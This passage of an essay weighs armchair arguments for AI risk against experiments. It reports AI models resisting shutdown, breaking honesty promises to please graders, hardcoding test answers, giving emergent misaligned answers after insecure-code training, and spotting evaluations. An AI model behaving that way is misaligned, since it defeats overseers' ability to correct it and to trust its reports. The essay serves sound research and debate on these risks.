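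Thorstad also questions whether the shuffled rewards could easily have occurred. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most shufflings favour a crime. It doesn't follow that Thorstad is lucky not to be a criminal, because his values didn't come from shuffling during his upbringing, and an AI system's values don't come from shuffling during training.

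This is a good objection to counting, but Thorstad also makes an armchair prediction of his own. He argues that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is good evidence that the model knows what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what a much more powerful system would do.

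Another philosopher, Gallow, assumes for the sake of argument in *Instrumental Divergence* that a superintelligence would get its desires at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Gallow finds that instrumental reasoning creates some biases, towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Unlike Turner's agent, which cares only about which states it visits, Gallow's can also care about what it does along the way. For example, an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to dismantle humanity for materials. Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair".

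Some defenders reply that real goals are nothing like random desires about whole histories of the universe. If such desires are allowed, any behaviour, even pointless twitching, is optimal for some desire. The goals that people would actually give a machine are simpler and often add up over time, as profits do, and more of them reward staying in operation. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces random goals with assumptions about the goals that machines will really have. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim might predict little, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer.

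Turner later became a sharp critic of this kind of reasoning. In a March 2024 memo, he says he "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving power-seeking theorems. He mainly regrets having treated reward as what a trained agent wants. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher reward, and the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. This does not establish that the network ends up wanting reward, or wanting anything.

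The memo also repeats an example from another essay, about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the hundred million possible pairs. Such networks generalise to new sums, even though almost all the functions that get those 992 right give nonsense on the rest. Anyone who only counted functions would have expected the network to fail. Turner's main target is the argument that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that pretend to share our aims while pursuing their own, because there are more ways to be a schemer than not. Turner, who calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", includes his own theorems in the criticism.

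Turner's change of mind doesn't extend to AIs that companies deliberately train to act as agents, which companies now do a great deal. He also has a higher opinion of the theorem's sequel, which he presented in 2022. The sequel doesn't assume optimality, and it covers any way of making decisions that one can direct at different goals by changing a setting. Turner thinks this result "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents". But it relies on counting settings, and training doesn't pick settings at random. The theorems are a reason to take the off-switch problem seriously, but nobody can use them to work out how likely a particular model is to resist being switched off.

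### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on theorems than on an analogy with evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and we ended up loving ice cream. Evolution also gave peacocks enormous tails. Nobody could easily have predicted either outcome from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training an AI to be helpful will likewise give it preferences that fit the training in some roundabout way, and that these preferences will diverge from what its makers wanted once the AI has more power.

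Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection and gradient descent work very differently. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error, acts on every parameter directly. In their view, evolution is more like training an algorithm that then trains a network, so its odd results are no surprise. They think human learning is a better comparison. If someone is raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral, you can predict very reliably that they will think so too.

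The best reply is that fine control over a model's parameters doesn't give fine control over its preferences. Training corrects what a model does on the training examples. If two sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour there, the examples don't favour either, however many parameters the method adjusts. Someone who never lends at interest might believe that it is wrong or might only want to fit in, and we could find out which by moving them to a city where lending at interest is normal.

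Artificial agents have learned the wrong goal even though gradient descent could adjust every parameter. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys in a video game. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that this agent was very simple, and that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

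If the question were only about possibility, I think the reply would win, even without evolution as an example. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that good preferences are vanishingly unlikely. Showing that many bad preferences would fit the training isn't enough to support this, since many bad functions also fit the 992 sums. The claim depends on which preferences training favours among those that fit, and evolution is only one example of a rather different process.

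### A result that few researchers expected

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that a broadly trained model can generalise very strangely. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humanity, and others praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

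Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and those models did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for a security class. So flawed code alone doesn't explain the result. The effect seems to depend on what sort of assistant would add the flaw without telling the user, which fits Amodei's view that training selects a character.

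Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. This was a sensible check, because almost any result looks predictable to people who already know it.

The experiment is awkward for optimists. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad code produced a model that expressed admiration for Hitler, which fits poorly with the claim, made nine months later by Barnett and colleagues, that you do get what you train for. GPT-4o's broad knowledge did not prevent this, although Thorstad's argument might have given reason to hope it would. If anything, the model needed that knowledge to play a villain.

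But the villainous character was a familiar human type, which a theory of alien drives would not predict. And if bad traits come in a bundle, good traits may too, so training a model to behave well in a few areas could make it behave better in many others. Confident pessimists can no more claim to have predicted this than confident optimists can.

### Why thought experiments are still needed

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of posts, that engineers who take their own field's history seriously should give thought experiments significant weight. The title comes from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how large systems can differ in kind from small ones. Uranium, for example, sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Steinhardt thinks machine learning has gone through similar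 changes and will go through more, so someone who reasons only from present systems will miss some of what matters about future ones.

Steinhardt also argues that experimental findings generalise surprisingly far, even to systems that differ in kind from those tested. This is compatible with his case for thought experiments, since a system can change abruptly in some respects and hardly at all in others. Reasoning alone is unlikely to reveal which respects will change abruptly. But researchers can use it to identify possible failures, such as a model that behaves well only because it knows someone is watching, and then look for them while models are still too weak to do much harm.

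## What experiments on real models have added

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues, set an agenda for finding such failures in working systems. They remarked that talk of extreme scenarios can become needlessly speculative, and wrote instead about a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. This is King Midas's problem in a form that engineers can test, by building the robot and counting how often it happens.

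In 2023 Anthropic, by then run by Amodei, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that the space of possible systems and failures is "difficult to traverse from the armchair alone". Someone who only reasons may fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic still saw a role for theory and expected good experiments to improve it. It also argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers need access to the largest models. That conclusion is convenient for a company that builds such models, but it may be right.

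### Wrong goals or no goal

In the classic argument, a machine has the wrong goal and pursues it well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether the mistakes of real models fit this description. The study also tested a 2023 suggestion by one of its own authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent.

They split a model's error into two parts:

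error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance. A machine pursuing a wrong goal should keep missing in the same direction, like the model that always answers 3. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

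Researchers generally put each question to a model at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included science exams, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. When asked one question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

Across these tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer, but even among answers to the same question, the long ones varied more than the short ones, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure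 that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got bigger, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to keep moving towards it.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That supports Amodei's objection to treating a model as a single-minded optimiser, but it is weaker evidence against catastrophe than it sounds. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Inconsistent answers also don't imply inconsistent aims, just as a burglar who tries a different window every night is still trying to break in.

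The choice of tasks matters more. The tasks had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that what training rewarded did not differ meaningfully from what people wanted. The classic argument for AI risk is about cases where the two do differ. Hägele and colleagues worry that in those cases, the mismatch would come to account for most of the errors of very capable models, as other kinds of error shrink.

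### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores what the model produces. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, watching the model doesn't reveal which it has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

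Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and the developers prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code. If each tends to use the quotation marks its own grader is supposed to like, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the developers'.

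The method worked better when it set two authorities against each other. In trial runs with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and complied. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

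They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The most striking result came from cases where the model had promised to be honest and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise, and each figure is based on about 300 runs.

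| Point in training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Turner is right that a trained network doesn't necessarily want reward, but in this run the later model's behaviour depended heavily on what it took the reward to be. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests made the effect larger, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

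The result may not hold for a model that has also gone through safety training, and Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the LessWrong user vigji reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course and used a different model from o3, so it doesn't overturn the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

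Misbehaviour can also be both grader-pleasing and incoherent. Models routinely write a test's expected answers into their code, or play down problems with their work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like what a motive to score well would produce.

### Why a trait spreads

Evolutionary biologists have an equation for how selection changes the frequency of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the Price equation is:

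change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and weight ÷ average weight

Here the weight is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of an answer, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and that training gives those answers a weight of 1.5 and all others a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.045 and the average weight is 1.05, so the trait's frequency rises by about 4 percentage points, to 14 per cent. Guessing can spread without being rewarded itself if answers containing it tend to score better, much as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked what happened in the language models they trained.

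In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood quantitatively study the related question of which training pressures make misaligned traits more common. They say that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion, and they want measurements that can test those arguments. Their mathematics predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

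A toy calculation shows why this might be so. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rewarded attempts, spread evenly over the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn up to 500 rewards if there are two environments, but at most 10 if there are a hundred. A strategy that works everywhere can earn up to 1,000 in either case. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model of the same problem, similarly implies that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it starts out very rare.

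This closely resembles the argument about varied training that Amodei called vague, but it is now precise enough to be proved wrong. Researchers can measure how often a trait occurs and how closely it correlates with reward, then vary the training and see whether the prediction holds. This addresses the complaint that such arguments can't be tested.

But the mathematics doesn't show which general strategy will win. Doing what people intend also works across environments and can score as well as seeking reward when the grader is accurate, though seeking reward has the advantage when the grader is flawed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that such motives will arise, partly because of a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the grader, so a model that does so is still following instructions.

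Seeking reward also differs from seeking power. A model that changes its quotation marks to please a grader isn't gathering resources, and most coding tasks offer no reward for control over the world. Moving from seeking reward to seeking power takes a further step. A model that cares about its score for its own sake might try to take control of the process that produces it. A model that seeks approval to protect some other aim would have no reason to behave well once the graders no longer had power over it. Højmark and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their method can't distinguish these two kinds of model, and the o3 results don't show that either danger is real.

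### The off switch and the chimpanzees

Researchers have reported that some models resist shutdown, which resembles a classic prediction about AI risk. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed that the models were responding to ambiguous instructions rather than trying to preserve themselves. The models had been told to finish their tasks and to allow shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

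Palisade Research, which had reported the behaviour, later used clearer instructions and still found that some models resisted shutdown, so ambiguity may not explain all of it. Even if it does, a model that puts its task before shutdown is doing something close to what the classic argument predicts in the work of Omohundro and Bostrom, who expected a system to protect itself for the sake of its goals. But if a clear instruction reliably stops the behaviour, developers can easily fix it, at least in present models.

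Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers studying AI scheming tend to read too much into what models do. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people took this for a new compound word, but she may just have noticed some water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing followed prompts from the teachers.

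Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and describe models in words that assume the motives the study was supposed to establish. These faults mean that some of the evidence against the armchair charge is poor, but they don't imply that the risk is imaginary.

One good anecdote can still refute the claim that no model would ever attempt blackmail. Showing that models tend to do it, or why, takes rates and comparisons, and some of the newer work has them. The emergent-misalignment team, for example, trained comparison models on secure code. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which a user asks for an odd number and the model chooses an even one because the grader rewards even numbers, but they label it cherry-picked and base their conclusions on hundreds of runs. Terrace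 could not repeat his experiment with Nim that many times. The complaint about language is harder to answer. "Reward-seeking" sounds like a motive, even though Højmark and colleagues define it by how much behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for such work, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to refute its central claim. The sample is small, and only Navaie coded it. Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field whose results are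 meant to inform decisions about catastrophe. The failed replication on Olmo 3 is the sort of check that was missing, and vigji published the code and all the outputs so that others can check it.

Navaie wants researchers to examine every claim of safety as though it were false, because some of the possible harms are irreversible. A sceptic about AI risk could reasonably ask them to examine claims of danger the same way, and independent replication would help test both kinds of claim.

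### One try

Even if all these experiments were impeccable, they would still be experiments on AIs that can't overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the central difficulty. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed. Once an AI is strong enough, the methods have to work "on the first try", because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

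Barnett and colleagues question why there would be such a sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to switch off but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to go through a similar stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people can still notice problems and correct them. Similarly, they argue that many generations of genetic engineering could produce people able to defeat everyone else, but that it would be wrong to say we had only one try at making it safe. They also point out that between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it, without finding a general solution to alignment.

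Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a related objection with an analogy about dragons. They say that if you try to enslave young dragons, it makes little difference how quickly they grow up, because the adults will act together to kill you. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. This criticism of the analogy is hard to dispute.

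Still, there is a first time even when growth is gradual, just as a girl who grows a little every month will have a first day on which she can beat her father at arm-wrestling. Gradual growth provides a last test that closely resembles the real case, and time to act on the result if the growth is slow enough. But the resemblance helps only if behaviour changes about as gradually as ability does. In the o3 experiment, changing what the late model believed about its grader and its developers raised the rate of broken promises from 9 to 87 per cent, without any comparable change in its abilities. An AI that came to believe nobody could correct it any longer might change just as abruptly.

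Patching may also work less well than the record suggests. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a model out of bad behaviour might only change its beliefs about what graders reward in particular settings. Recent models also show more signs of detecting when they are being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader's preferences and a user's as a test. Anthropic raised a similar possibility in 2023, writing that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

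The o3 experiment also gives Mechanize's position some support. The researchers planted false beliefs in the model and found how much its honesty depended on what it believed, while it was still too weak to be a threat. They might likewise plant the belief that nobody is supervising a model any more, and see what it does. They would learn little if the model could spot the planted belief, but when Højmark and colleagues searched their own transcripts for that kind of doubt, they found no clear instance.
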